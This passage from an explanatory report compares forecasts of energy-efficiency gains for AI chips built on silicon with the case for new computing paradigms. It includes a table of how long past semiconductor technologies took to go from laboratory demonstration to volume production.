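Liu and Wong give the industry's case for staying with silicon. They report that "energy-efficient performance", which combines energy per operation with speed, has tripled every two years for 15 years, and they expect this to continue through new materials, packaging and better design. Twenty years of tripling gives 59,000-fold, but this is the product of gains in energy efficiency and speed. If the two contribute equally, energy efficiency rises about 240-fold, so even this optimistic forecast would roughly reach the 207-fold ceiling that Ho and colleagues found. In *Grand Challenge R&D Priorities for U.S. Government Semiconductor Investments* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association says 100-fold to 1,000-fold gains are possible for whole systems that run AI models, at similar power, but only with "transformative innovation" in everything from memory to the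 models themselves.

The opposing view also starts from the slowdown in transistors. ARIA (2024) argues that progress in computing has begun to hit a wall, and the University of Oxford, describing the same programme, writes that further progress "can only come by breaking out of existing computer paradigms". This is wrong about the present, since performance per dollar of AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 on ordinary silicon. The people who make the argument are also raising or spending money for alternatives. Their case is much stronger for the long run, because specialised design has already made most of its one-time gains and even the most favourable version of the 2023 model allows at most a 45,000-fold increase.

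What divides the two sides, then, is mostly how large a gain one wants and how soon. For a hundredfold gain, silicon is the better bet. Beyond about a thousandfold, some new device has to arrive, and past devices arrived slowly:

| Technology | First laboratory demonstration | Volume production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin-shaped transistor | 1989 | 2012 | 23 |
| Gate-all-around transistor | 1988 | 2022 | 34 |
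| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
| Carbon-nanotube transistor | 1998 | not yet | 28 so far |

The first three changes were comparatively easy, since chip designers could keep their circuits, their software and most of the factory. They are also the ones that succeeded. On that record, a device first shown in 2026 would reach volume production between about 2049 and 2060. Reversible and analog chips could take less time because ordinary factories can make them. Ice River, for example, uses a 22-nanometre process. Work on both also began long ago, and reversible logic has been in laboratories for some thirty years.

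A new technology also has to beat the silicon chips on sale when it reaches the market. If the best chips keep gaining 40% a year, a laboratory device ten times as efficient as today's chips would lose its lead in seven years, and one a hundred times as efficient would lose it in fourteen. IBM spent years on a superconducting computer and gave up in 1983, in large part because silicon kept improving. The alternatives will become much more attractive if silicon stalls. The efficiency trend and the 2023 ceiling together imply that this would happen in the late 2030s or the 2040s.
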